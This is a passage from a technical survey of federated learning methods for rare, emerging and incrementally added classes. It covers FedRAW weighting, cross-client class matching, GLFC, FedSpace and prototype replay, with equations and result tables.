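The slow clients were only moderately slower, taking 1.5 to 3 seconds per update while the others took 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This reduced the six holders' share of all updates from 20% to about 10%. The two holders of any one class together sent about one update in thirty, so a window of ten updates usually contained none from them. Between those updates, the other clients kept pushing that class's score down, as they did with LDAP.

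### One slot per client and a rarity score

FedRAW changes only how the server handles the models it receives. In FedFa's window, a fast client can occupy several slots at once, but FedRAW allows each client only one. A new model from a client replaces that client's old one. This doesn't remove any other client's model, so a slow client's model stays in its slot longer.

The second change is to the weights. Before training starts, each client $i$ reports what fraction of its data belongs to each class $l$, written $\text{freq}(l,i)$. The server counts each class's holders, which gives its coverage, and computes a rarity score for every client:

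$$S_i = \sum_l \frac{\text{freq}(l,i)}{\text{coverage}(l)}$$

It then averages the models $\theta_i$ in the buffer $B$ in proportion to these scores:

$$w_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_{j \in B} S_j}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i \in B} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Data from a class with two holders therefore count ten times as much as data from a class with 20. FedRAW applies a client's weight to every parameter of the model, whereas Class-Competence Aggregation reweights only the output rows.

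### What the two changes achieve

The researchers also ran tests on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and two collections of skin-lesion images (HAM10000 and ISIC 2019). In each dataset, they gave two classes only two holders each and again made those holders slow. They compared FedRAW with CA2FL, a method that stores every client's last update (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling the Data Heterogeneity in Asynchronous Federated Learning with Cached Update Calibration*). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

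| Dataset | FedFa, rare | FedBuff, rare | CA2FL, rare | FedRAW, rare | FedFa, overall | FedRAW, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 6.0 | 13.4 | 25.7 | 30.2 ± 4.2 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 44.9 | 33.8 ± 19.0 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| HAM10000 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 45.3 | 43.2 ± 17.7 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| ISIC 2019 | 29.6 | 22.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 ± 1.6 | 68.0 | 68.4 |

FedRAW beats FedFa on the rare classes of all four datasets with little or no loss of overall accuracy. The F1 for rare classes also rises, from 10.5% to 37.9% on EMNIST, so the model isn't just guessing them more often. The size of the gain is much less certain. Several of the paper's comparisons use the same EMNIST setting and random seed, yet FedRAW's accuracy on rare classes ranges from 21.6% to 40.6% across them, though it beats FedFa in each.

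Waiting for every client still works better. Synchronous FedAvg, with all 30 clients in every round, reached 38.2% on the rare EMNIST classes and between 53% and 65% on the rare classes in the other datasets. An operator with 30 hospitals and no deadline might reasonably prefer to wait.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the weights:

| Version | Rare accuracy, EMNIST | Rare accuracy, HAM10000 | Updates with a rare-class holder in the buffer, EMNIST |
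|---|---|---|---|
| FedFa | 6.0 | 12.8 | 60.2% |
| One slot per client only | 7.9 | 15.4 | 73.7% |
| Rarity weights only | 35.2 | 53.8 | 59.9% |
| Both | 30.2 | 43.2 | 72.7% |

The weights alone did better than the full method on both datasets. Bajpai and colleagues defend the one-slot rule by arguing that it makes results more consistent between runs. But on HAM10000, the standard deviation was 17.7 points with the rule and 11.5 without it. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but these results give little reason to include the rule.

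Neither change helps much if the holders rarely report. When the holders were 20 times slower than the other clients, each sent only about 11 of the 5,000 updates, and FedRAW's accuracy on the rare classes was 0.83%.

FedRAW can also make two similar rare classes interfere with each other. When cats and dogs were the rare classes in CIFAR-10, its accuracy on them was 34.4%, 1.4% and 7.5% in three runs, and the average was below FedFa's. The model labelled more than a third of the dogs as cats. Two variants of a new network attack might interfere in the same way.

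### Remembering the last update

CA2FL deals with slow holders by reusing what they sent before. If $h_i$ is the last update the server stored from client $i$, $\bar h$ is the average of these over all clients, and $\Delta_i$ is a new update from one of the clients $S$ in the buffer, the server changes the model in the direction

$$v = \bar h + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(\Delta_i - h_i)$$

A slow holder thus keeps contributing through $\bar h$ between reports. Chang and colleagues use a similar method, ACE, which averages the latest gradient from every client each time one of them reports. They prove that this removes the bias from unequal participation, though the stored gradients may still be out of date.

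CA2FL was well ahead of FedRAW on CIFAR-10, about level on HAM10000 and behind on the other two datasets. CA2FL never gives a holder more than an equal share, but the server has to store an update for every client. That is easy with 30 clients, but with a million phones and a model of 1.3 million parameters, the updates would take up about five terabytes.

### When one client gets nearly all the weight

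*As an illustration*, suppose that half of a client's data belongs to a class that only it holds, and 100 clients hold each of the other classes. Its rarity score is

$$\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.505$$

An ordinary client scores 0.01, so in a buffer with four ordinary clients, the holder gets $0.505/0.545$, or about 93%, of the weight. It would still get more than half in a buffer of 51 clients.

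The other four clients then have only 7% of the weight, so the new shared model is almost a copy of the holder's model, including the backbone and the rows for all the old classes. Any forgetting in the holder's local training carries over almost in full. The holder's model also stays in the buffer for at least five updates and dominates each one unless another holder reports.

Staleness adds to the danger because FedRAW averages whole models. A slow holder started from an old version of the shared model, so giving its model 93% of the weight also undoes most of what other clients have contributed since. Xu and colleagues describe a version of FedFa that avoids this by adding the clients' changes to the current model. A large weight would then amplify the holder's own changes without bringing back the old parameters.

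FedRAW does not limit a client's weight. Bajpai and colleagues test a 30% cap only where one client lies about its labels, but the cap seems a sensible precaution with honest holders too. In the illustration, it would leave 17.5% for each of the other four clients.

Their main experiments could not show the full problem, because a class with two holders counts at most ten times as much as one with 20, whereas the holder's score in the illustration is 50 times an ordinary client's. Even so, the results show signs of damage when the buffer is small. In single runs on EMNIST with a buffer of three, overall accuracy was 68.9% with FedRAW and 77.0% with FedFa. With a buffer of five, it was 74.0% with FedRAW and 79.7% with FedFa. With ten or 20 slots, the difference was less than a percentage point.

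Hard and colleagues saw a more extreme case with two methods of their own. One applies late updates to a second copy of the model. After tuning for accuracy on the slow clients' digits, it reached 99.2% on them but only 65.2% overall, the lowest of all the methods compared. The other uses late updates to build "teacher" models, which the other clients partly imitate while they train on their own data. It reached 91.7% on the slow digits and 87.0% overall, the highest overall accuracy in the comparison, so learning from late holders need not harm the other classes.

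### When the score is too low

The rarity score can also miss a class that needs more weight. In the LDAP experiment, every attack had two holders by this definition, because the MSSQL client had 22 LDAP examples. The LDAP client's data were also 71% benign traffic, which all five clients had. With all five models in the buffer, the LDAP client's weight would be 14.6%, less than an equal share of 20%. Without the 22 examples, it would be 20.5%. Coverage counts clients equally whether they have one example of a class or thousands, so a few stray or mislabelled examples can reduce a real holder's weight.

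### When the class is new

Bajpai and colleagues compute FedRAW's scores once, before training, and acknowledge that the method can't compensate for a class that appears later. Clients with data on a new attack would keep the scores they had before it arrived. To update the scores, clients would have to report their labels again, perhaps whenever they confirm a new class. Under asynchronous training, they may report at very different times. *Cross-task Calibration for Asynchronous Federated Continual Learning*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, addresses this situation.

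Suppose all 1,000 sites in the earlier example hold every old class, and the new attack makes up half of each holder's data. The first site to report it would get about 99% of the weight in a buffer shared with four ordinary sites. A single holder in the buffer would get 93% once ten sites had reported the attack, and 58% once 100 had. It makes sense for the weight to fall as the attack spreads, but it starts far too high. Even if the attack made up only 1% of the first site's data, that site would get 73%. A cap on the weight would be essential early on, when the holder has few examples and its model is least reliable.

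The server also needs a rule for models that clients were already training when it added the new output row, since those models come back without that row. It could fill in the missing row with the row's current values, so that late clients neither erase nor weaken it.

Label reports reveal who holds a rare class, as F1 reports do in Class-Competence Aggregation, and repeated reports would also show roughly when an attack reached a company. Bajpai and colleagues consider such reports acceptable in federations of organisations such as hospitals. Secure aggregation could help here too by counting the holders of each class so that clients can compute their own scores, but a high score would still reveal that a client holds some rare class.

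## Deciding whether two devices have found the same new class

FedRAW and Class-Competence Aggregation (CCA) both rely on labels that mean the same thing at every client. If two clients report the same new attack under different names, FedRAW counts two classes, each held by one client, and CCA trains two output rows that compete for the same traffic.

*Zero-Shot Federated Learning with New Classes for Audio Classification* (Gudur and Perepu, 2021) contains an early direct statement of this problem. When two users each teach their device a new voice command, the server can't listen to the recordings to check whether both commands are the same word. This is easier than grouping unlabelled examples, because each user has labelled their own.

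### Rebuilding inputs from a model

The devices start with eight spoken keywords, such as "yes" and "left". During training, some devices encounter the emerging classes, "stop" or "go". A second version uses eight city sounds, with sirens and street music as the new classes.

The server and all devices share a public dataset with examples of the eight old classes. The devices may run different networks, which rules out averaging their parameters. Instead, the server combines the scores that their models give to the public examples. When a device reports a new class, the procedure changes:

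1. The device trains a new model on the public data together with its new examples, and sends the weights of the last layer to the server.
2. The server measures how similar the output rows are. For rows $w_i$ and $w_j$, it uses the cosine of the angle between them:
$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$
Similar classes tend to have similar rows.
3. For each class, the server draws softmax targets, which are lists of probabilities that the model might plausibly output for an example of that class. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of positive numbers that sum to 1, and uses the similarities as its parameters. Suppose "go" has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with "no" and 0.1 with "stop", and ignore the other words. The targets for "go" then average 59% "go", 35% "no" and 6% "stop".
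4. Starting from random noise, the server adjusts an input $x$ until the output of the model $M$ is close to a target $y$:
$$\bar{x} = \arg\min_x L(y, M(x))$$
Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The result is a "data impression", an artificial input that the model classifies like a real example.
5. The server groups the impressions from different devices with k-medoids. This algorithm picks $k$ of the impressions as centres and assigns every other impression to the nearest one, so as to keep the distances small. Each group counts as one class.
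6. The server adds the new impressions to the public dataset and the new class to the list of labels.

Impressions from different networks can be compared, unlike output rows, because all devices take the same kind of input. The last step also gives every device artificial examples of a word it has never encountered, which could counter suppression.

The description is incomplete at step 4, which needs the whole network, not just its last layer. A device would have to send its full model or build the impressions itself. Gudur and Perepu call the impressions anonymised, but they don't test how much an impression reveals about the original recordings.

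### What the accuracies measure

Gudur and Perepu ran one experiment with three devices and another with ten. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after a device's own update ("local") and after the server's update ("global"). The three-device figures are averages over all rounds, and the ten-device figures are final values.

| Experiment | Dataset | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 devices, 10 rounds | Keywords | 91.0 | 94.4 |
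| 3 devices, 10 rounds | Sounds | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| 10 devices, 30 rounds | Keywords | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| 10 devices, 30 rounds | Sounds | 78.2 | 82.5 |

In the small experiment, two devices receive "stop" in round 4. In round 8, one receives more examples of "stop" and the other receives "go". This gives the server one pair of classes to merge and another to keep apart. In the larger experiment, three devices receive "stop" and one receives "go", all between rounds 3 and 7, while some devices also switch to a different network.

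The gains show that the devices benefit from working together, but not that the server matched the new classes correctly. The third device in the small experiment never received a new class, yet it gained 3.2 points on keywords and 4.2 on sounds, the largest sound gain of the three. Much of the improvement probably comes from sharing the old classes.

It is also unclear how well the test covers the new classes, because the test set is the public dataset, which starts with only the eight old ones. The only additions that Gudur and Perepu describe are data impressions, so the new classes are either missing from the test or represented only by artificial inputs. The score of 96.5% would be strong evidence of success if all ten keywords were equally common in the test, since a model that missed both new ones could then score at most 80%. Devices with new classes also train on the public dataset,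 which could inflate their scores on the old classes.

The clustering has a more basic problem. The server sets the number of clusters to the number of new labels, so the labels determine how many new classes it finds. If two devices both report "stop", there is one cluster, and k-medoids puts every impression in it regardless of what the users said. If one of them had labeled the same word "halt", there would be two clusters, and the server would split a single class. The published algorithm also averages the impressions of all devices that share a new label before it clusters them. Gudur and Perepu report that the clusters map back to the right devices and show plots of them, but they give no error rate for the matching.

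### Merging classes by their average features

Hendryx, Walls and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Reconnaissance*, proposed a much simpler way to combine what clients know about a new class. The server first trains a backbone on a set of base classes and then freezes it. A client with a few examples of a new class computes their prototype, the average of their feature vectors, and sends it to the server with the number of examples. If the server already has a prototype $\mu$ from $N$ examples, and a client sends $\bar z$ from $n$ examples, the merged prototype is

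$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(\bar z - \mu)$$

*As an illustration*, suppose there are only two features. Client A has 10 examples with prototype (2, 4), and client B has 30 with prototype (4, 0). The merged prototype is

$$(2, 4) + \tfrac{30}{40}\,(2, -4) = (3.5,\ 1)$$

This is exactly the average of all 40 examples, although neither client has shared any of them.

To classify an input, the model computes its distance $d_c$ to the prototype of each class $c$ and gives that class a probability proportional to $e^{-d_c}$. An input at (3, 1) is 0.5 away from the merged prototype. If the only other class is an old one at (0, 4), 4.2 away, the new class gets a probability of about 98%. Clients without the class don't contribute to its average, so they don't dilute or suppress it.

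Suppose instead that A and B had found two different classes and the server had merged them. A typical example from A, at (2, 4), is 3.4 from the merged prototype but only 2 from the old class, so the model assigns it to the old class. Keeping two prototypes for what is really one class is easier to repair. The model will give some examples one name and some the other, but the server can merge the prototypes later. It can undo a merger only if it has kept each client's contribution, so it should keep classes separate when in doubt.

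Hendryx and colleagues tested the method on photographs from 100 classes, 50 used for pretraining and 50 introduced afterwards. In each round, five clients each receive 30 images from each of five new classes, until the images run out. The score is the mean of accuracy on the old classes and accuracy on the new ones, with all 100 classes as possible answers.

| Method | Final score (%) |
|---|---|
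| One model trained on all the data | 47.1 |
| Prototypes, computed from all stored feature vectors | 37.4 |
| Prototypes, merged as a running average | 36.3 |
| iCaRL, which retrains on stored images | 20.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new classes only | 1.3 |

Ordinary training ended close to the 1% expected from random guessing. Prototypes did far better, and also beat an adapted version of iCaRL in which clients send actual images to the server. The two prototype versions should give the same result in theory, and Hendryx and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused the difference.

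The results depend heavily on the frozen backbone. The score rose almost in proportion to the number of classes used for pretraining, although each setting was run only once. A larger network did worse because it overfitted the base classes. If a new class differs from the base classes in ways the backbone never learned to detect, its prototype will be poor however many clients contribute.

The benchmark doesn't test matching, because Hendryx and colleagues assume that someone at each client identifies the new class correctly. Later work on prototypes makes a similar assumption. *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (2026) describes the standard method as the same weighted average, taken over classes that all clients number the same way.

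### When the label lists differ

Researchers have since made more progress with clients that use different lists of labels. The simplest approach is a central register, as in *AFCL* (2025), where each client that joins sends the server its set of classes and the server sorts them into known and new. This works for classes that nobody expected, but it relies on clients using the same name for the same class.

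In *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025) consider drug companies that don't want competitors to know which compounds they study. The server knows every client's labels, but sends each client only the output rows for its own labels. The server then averages each row over the clients that have that class. Because a client never receives the rows for classes it doesn't have, it can't suppress those classes. On two image datasets, this worked about as well as giving every client the full list of labels. All classes were present from the start, and the justification for the method assumes that a label means the same thing at every client that uses it.

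When devices use different names for the same class, matching them requires some way to compare what the names mean. In *Navigating Alignment for Non-identical Client Class Sets*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start each class from a numerical representation of its name, learned from a collection of texts. In one test, nine people wore motion sensors, and each person's data had labels for only five of 18 activities. The macro F1 was 68.9% with FedAvg, 87.2% with their method, and 83.4% with their method without the names. On medical codes, the gain from 35.0% to 38.0% came entirely from the names. No new classes appeared during training in either test.

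The server can treat similar representations of two class names as evidence that the classes match, but not as proof. In the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, "toilet" and "bathing" ended up close together because they often occur in the same context.

Two names for the same class may also differ only in how specific they are. One site may report a "denial-of-service attack" and another an "LDAP attack", and both are right. *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) studies this problem with photographs and a shared tree of categories, in which one client may label a picture "bird" and another "Brahminy kite". The paper's score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for an answer nearby in the tree. When each client lacked the names of 90% of the most specific ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier's score fell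 from 0.66 to 0.37. A classifier that compares each category only with its siblings in the tree fell from 0.62 to 0.57, because training on one category lowers the scores of only its siblings. Training a separate network for each branch improved the results further. However, a truly new attack has no place in the tree until someone adds one.

### One name for two things

Ignoring contradictory labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, gave two groups of clients the same ten kinds of photograph but shuffled the labels differently for each group. FedAvg reached 40.8% accuracy, about half the 79.5% reached with a separate model for each group. This is roughly what one would expect if the shared model can match only one group's labels on most pictures.

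Brännvall's own method reached 80.8% with a single model. It gives the model 32 extra numbers that describe how the client's data vary, with the labels included as additional columns. Shuffling the labels only reorders those columns, so two clients with identical data and contradictory labels would get the same 32 numbers. The model therefore probably distinguished clients by chance differences in their data, which wouldn't help with a client that joined later. The experiment also trained the model on pooled data rather than by federated averaging.

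A few contradictory clients do less harm if the others agree. In one experiment in *Federated Concept-Based Models*, some clients swapped the labels of some concepts. Accuracy barely changed when this affected 30% of the concepts at 30% of the clients, but it dropped visibly when both figures were 60%. If only two clients hold an emerging class and they disagree, half of its holders are wrong and there is no majority to outweigh the error. The paper leaves it to future work to detect such conflicts before the server merges the updates.

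The server cannot apply one table of corrections to every client when clients make different mistakes. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) deals with this case, in which one client might label a class as 7 and another might label it as 12.

### Comparing a new class with the old ones

The server can't match new classes by name alone if every client invents its own names. *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026) proves that a server which sees only such private names for $K$ classes finds the correct matching with probability $1/K!$, which is 50% for two classes and less than 1% for five. To do better, the server needs something the clients share, such as public reference examples or model parameters. One of the two methods from 2021 uses the public dataset for this, and the other uses the frozen backbone.

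With a shared backbone, the server could compare prototypes before merging them. Suppose two clients draw $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples from the same class, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the features within it. The expected squared distance between their prototypes is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

This is $0.13\,\sigma^2$ for 10 and 30 examples, and $0.4\,\sigma^2$ for five each. A much larger distance suggests two different classes, but it could also come from different equipment. *FedDAP* (2026) warns that a single prototype per class ignores such differences between clients. To allow for them, the server can measure how far apart two clients' prototypes usually are for the old classes they share, and merge new classes only if their prototypes are within that distance. Neither of the 2021 papers tests such a rule.

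If the clients use different networks, their prototypes are not directly comparable. *From Coordinate Matching to Structural Alignment* (2026) compares the relationships between prototypes instead, though it uses shared labels to decide which prototypes belong together. The same idea might work for new classes. Each site could report how similar its new attack is to each of the old classes, and the server could compare these lists. Gudur and Perepu's similarity matrix contains such a list in the row for the new class, but they use it only to generate softmax targets. Two different attacks that resemble the same old classes would also have similar lists, so an analyst would still need to confirm the match.

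## Learning classes in sequence without losing the old ones

After the clients agree on what a new class is, they still have to train the shared model to recognize it without making the model worse at recognizing the old ones. Hendryx and colleagues froze the backbone, which protects the old classes but may leave the model without the features a new class needs. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept training the whole network in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, whose title became the usual name for the problem.

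In federated class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in groups called tasks, and clients can store only a few examples of earlier classes. At test time the model isn't given the task an input belongs to, so it has to choose among all the classes so far. Dong and colleagues give the example of hospitals that share a model for diagnosing infectious diseases when Covid-19 appears. Many of them soon have Covid cases, and other hospitals with few records of the older diseases join because of the pandemic.

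### Three groups of clients

Their method, GLFC (Global-Local Forgetting Compensation), distinguishes three groups of clients during each task:

- Clients with old data only have stored examples from earlier tasks but none of the new classes.
- Clients with both have stored examples and new data.
- Clients with new data only have just joined and have nothing stored.

The main experiment introduces the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, in ten tasks of ten classes, with ten rounds per task. Training starts with 30 clients, and ten more join at each new task. The server draws ten clients per round, and each client can store 2,000 images. When a task begins, 90% of the existing clients get data for it, and each of them gets examples from a random 60% of the task's classes. The classes are new to the federation, but each one reaches many clients at once.

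### How a client notices a new task

Clients are not told when a new task begins, and neither a new label nor a drop in accuracy is a reliable sign of one. A label that is new to one client may belong to a class the model has already learned from other clients, and accuracy also varies with which clients are randomly chosen.

Each client instead measures how unsure the shared model is about the client's current data. If $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for example $i$, the average entropy over $N$ examples is

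$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}$$

When the entropy $H$ rises by at least 1.2 from one round to the next, the client treats this as the start of a new task. If other clients have already trained the model on that task's classes, its predictions for them should be fairly confident, so $H$ should stay low.

Suppose the model knows ten classes. On familiar images, it assigns 95% probability to one class and spreads the rest evenly, giving an entropy of about 0.31. On images of a new class, it splits the probability equally between five classes, giving an entropy of 1.61. The rise of 1.30 exceeds the threshold, but only because the client's data have switched completely to new classes. If the new class made up 10% of the data, the average entropy would rise by just 0.13. The new class would have to make up about 92% of the data to trigger the rule, so the rule suits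 experiments in which tasks arrive as blocks much better than detecting a new attack mixed into ordinary traffic. The rule also misses a new class that the model assigns to an old one with high confidence.

### Compensation and distillation

A client has far more images per new class than per old class, so local training favours the new classes. GLFC counters this by changing the loss function in two ways.

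Gradient compensation gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class of example $i$, the weight is

$$\frac{1-p_i}{\text{mean of } (1-p_j) \text{ over the group}}$$

GLFC computes the mean separately for old and new classes. Suppose a batch has three new images with $p = 0.2$, 0.6 and 0.7, and two old ones with $p = 0.9$ and 0.5. The new images get weights of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and the old ones get 0.33 and 1.67. The old image that the model is forgetting counts slightly more than the hardest new one. With a single mean for all five, its weight would be only 1.19. However, the average weight in each group is always 1, so new images still dominate if there are many more of them.

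Relation distillation has the new model imitate an old one, its teacher. Suppose "wolf" is a new class, and the teacher gives a picture of a wolf 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The ordinary target would be 0 for both old classes and 1 for "wolf". GLFC's target is 0.7, 0.1 and 1, so the model learns the new class while keeping its sense of how the old classes relate to it. (The model scores each class separately, so the values need not add up to 1.)

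Distillation does not prevent suppression of the new class. On a client with only old data, the target for "wolf" is zero for every image, so training there pushes the new class down, just as it did on clients without LDAP attacks under FedAvg. GLFC works despite this because so many clients hold each new class.

### A second server to choose the teacher

A poor teacher passes on its own gaps, and no single client can tell which old model is best, because each has examples of only some classes. GLFC therefore adds a "proxy server" with a small test set of its own:

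1. When a client notices a new task, it picks one typical image of each new class and alters it to hide details.
2. It runs the image through a small four-layer network and sends the proxy server the resulting gradient, which is the change that training on this image would make to the network.
3. The proxy server shuffles the gradients from all clients and works out each label from the signs in the last layer. Starting from random noise, it then adjusts an artificial image until its gradient matches the one it received.
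4. It tests the shared model on these rebuilt images after every round and keeps the most accurate version, which becomes the teacher when the next task begins.

Step 3 deliberately uses a known attack on the privacy of federated learning. The only protection is the alteration in step 1, which Dong and colleagues illustrate with sample images but without a formal guarantee.

The proxy server collects gradients only in the first round of a task. If one client in 40 held a new class and the server sampled ten clients that round, there would be a 75% chance that the test images didn't include the class. The proxy server would then choose a teacher without testing it on that class.

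### What GLFC achieved

Dong and colleagues compared GLFC with single-machine methods that they had adapted to federated learning. The table gives accuracy in percent on all classes seen so far, averaged over ten tasks. For TinyImageNet, these are the first ten of 20 tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, adapted | 51.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Best adapted method | 61.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
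| GLFC | 66.9 | 57.0 | 54.9 |
| Without gradient compensation | 64.7 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| With iCaRL's simpler distillation | 65.8 | 47.3 | 44.8 |
| Without the proxy server | 64.6 | 52.8 | 50.3 |

(For CIFAR-100 without gradient compensation, the paper prints an average of 60.1, but the ten accuracies it lists average 64.7.)

Replacing relation distillation lowers accuracy by about ten points on the two harder datasets but hardly changes it on CIFAR-100. In a version with five tasks, increasing the memory from 500 to 2,000 images per client also raised final accuracy from 38.3% to 45.7%. Even the full method forgets a good deal. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, its accuracy fell from 90.0% on the first ten classes to 50.0% on all 100, although part of that fall comes from having more classes to choose from.

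### Each client in its own order

In GLFC's experiments, the whole federation moves from one task to the next together. In *Asynchronous Federated Continual Learning* (Shenaj, Toldo and colleagues, 2023), each client instead goes through the tasks in its own random order and at its own pace. The server still waits in each round for the clients it has drawn, unlike in FedFa or FedRAW.

Their method, FedSpace, stores no images. Clients send the server prototypes of their current classes, and the server keeps a running average $e_c$ for each class $c$. A client then makes artificial feature vectors for the classes it currently lacks:

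$$\hat e_c = e_c + r\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $r$ reflects how widely real features vary. The client trains its output layer on these vectors together with its own data, which counteracts the tendency of clients that lack a class to suppress it.

FedSpace has three other parts. The server pretrains the model on computer-generated fractal images, so that all clients start from useful features. A contrastive loss pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The server also sets the new shared model halfway between the clients' average and the previous model. This limits forgetting but also slows learning. If only one of five equally weighted participating clients holds a new class, that client's weight in the new model drops from 20% to 10%.

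Shenaj and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among 50, 100 or 500 clients and trained for 5,000 rounds, with five clients per round. They compared FedSpace with PASS, which also trains on noisy prototypes but has each client use only its own. The table shows final accuracy in percent on all 100 classes.

| Method | 50 clients | 100 clients | 500 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
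| PASS, adapted | 29.1 | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| FedSpace | 37.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Without shared prototypes | 30.8 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| Without pretraining | 35.7 | 25.9 | 19.0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 36.0 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| With ordinary averaging | 35.6 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

FedAvg does little better than guessing. FedSpace's lead over PASS is largest with 500 clients, when each client takes part in only about 50 rounds in total. In that setting, pretraining adds nine points and the slower server average adds eleven. With 100 clients, the slower average reduces accuracy.

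When clients learn tasks in random orders, a class that is new to one client is seldom new to the whole federation. If each of 50 clients starts with one of ten tasks at random, the chance that no client starts with a given task is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Nearly every class is therefore present on some client from the beginning, so few are emerging classes.

### When artificial examples go wrong

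Many later methods avoid storing images by training a generator, a second network that produces artificial images of old classes for replay. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) tests these methods when few clients hold a class and the clients are also not synchronized.

The alternative it proposes, projected rehearsal or PRO, is close to FedSpace's idea. For each old class, the server stores the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the features that the backbone produces. Clients draw artificial features from them:

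$$\tilde u = \mu + 0.1\,\sigma \odot \varepsilon$$

Clients mix artificial features in equal proportion with features of their current images. The artificial features pass through a small trainable layer, the adapter, before they reach the output layer, so they protect both layers. Accuracy was several points lower when the artificial features entered after the adapter.

Stored features go out of date as the backbone changes, so PRO trains the backbone only in the first two rounds of each task. A second version, PRO-MAX, also adjusts the stored means. Each client passes 128 of its images through the backbone before and after local training and records how far their features shift. It then uses the five images nearest to each old class to estimate that class's shift, and the server averages the clients' estimates.

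The main test uses CIFAR-100 again, with ten tasks and 20 clients, ten of which take part in each round. The researchers varied how many clients get data for each task and whether clients share one task order. In the last four columns, a client with data for a task sees only half of that task's classes. TARGET, MFCL and HR replay artificial images, and FedCBDR balances replay between classes. All four could replay 100 examples per old class, while PRO could replay 20. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

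| Method | Same order, all clients | Same order, 40% | Mixed orders, 80% | Mixed orders, 40% | Mixed orders, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET | 43.2 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 27.9 | 24.7 |
| MFCL | 44.0 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| HR | 45.3 | 41.7 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 28.8 |
| FedSpace | 39.3 | 37.8 | 40.1 | 33.8 | 29.2 |
| FedCBDR | 45.8 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 39.0 | 34.4 |
| PRO | 43.9 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
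| PRO-MAX | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 42.7 |

The generators can handle either difficulty alone. TARGET loses about four points when only 40% of clients have each task, and about three when task orders differ but most clients have each task. It loses 15 points when both difficulties occur together, while PRO and PRO-MAX lose less than one point in the same comparison.

The researchers tested the paper's explanation, that replay repeats the errors of badly learned classes, by giving only the fourth task less data or training. Accuracy on the later tasks fell by 13.4 points with TARGET, 6.4 with FedCBDR and 1.9 with PRO-MAX. Within each method, runs whose replayed examples looked less like real ones also lost more accuracy on later tasks. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a larger cut in data or training could cause both the less realistic examples and the later losses.

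PRO's advantage also depends on a warm-up, in which clients train the backbone on unlabelled images before the first task. These images seem to include classes that arrive later. Without the warm-up, PRO's accuracy in the setting with mixed orders and 40% of clients fell to 37.8%, below FedCBDR's 39.0%. The paper states that every method had the same warm-up, but its table of running times lists a warm-up only for PRO and PRO-MAX.

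PRO gives an emerging class little help at first. The server collects a class's statistics only in the last round of its task, and only from clients taking part in that round. Until then, clients without the class have no artificial features for it and can push its score down. If 2 of 20 clients hold the class and 10 take part in the last round, both holders miss it about 24% of the time.

### Classes that come and go

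Real data rarely arrive divided into separate tasks. *Knowledge-Aware Evolution for Task-Free Streaming Federated Continual Learning with Arbitrary Class Overlap* (Tan and Liu, 2026) studies a setting where each client receives a new batch of data every round, with no task boundaries, and classes may disappear and return. After each round, the client must discard the batch, except for what fits in a buffer of 1,000 examples. It must still be able to classify every class it has seen so far.

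Their method, FedKACE, adjusts the balance between old and new data continuously. The loss on buffered examples has the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{buffer}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{new}} \rVert^2}$$

where the gradients are those of the output layer. If the buffer's gradient is twice as long as the new data's, the model is fitting the old examples poorly, and they count four times as much in the next pass. To fill the buffer, FedKACE gives each class an equal number of places and prefers examples that the model finds uncertain or that lie near the boundary between classes. Each client also starts by using its own local model for predictions. It changes to the shared one when the shared model's confidence on the buffer has moved closer to its accuracy for two rounds in a row.

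FedKACE also prevents some suppression. A client compares only the classes in the current batch when it trains on new data, and only the classes it had already met when it replays the buffer. Its local training therefore never lowers the output row of a class it hasn't met. This resembles the method of Breitholtz and colleagues, in which clients never receive such rows. But a FedKACE client also excludes these classes from its predictions, so it can't recognise a new attack that has so far hit only other clients.

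In the tests, ten clients train for 100 rounds, each with five of 100 classes at a time. The table shows the average percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 over all rounds when each client keeps the same five classes for five rounds and when it gets five different ones every round.

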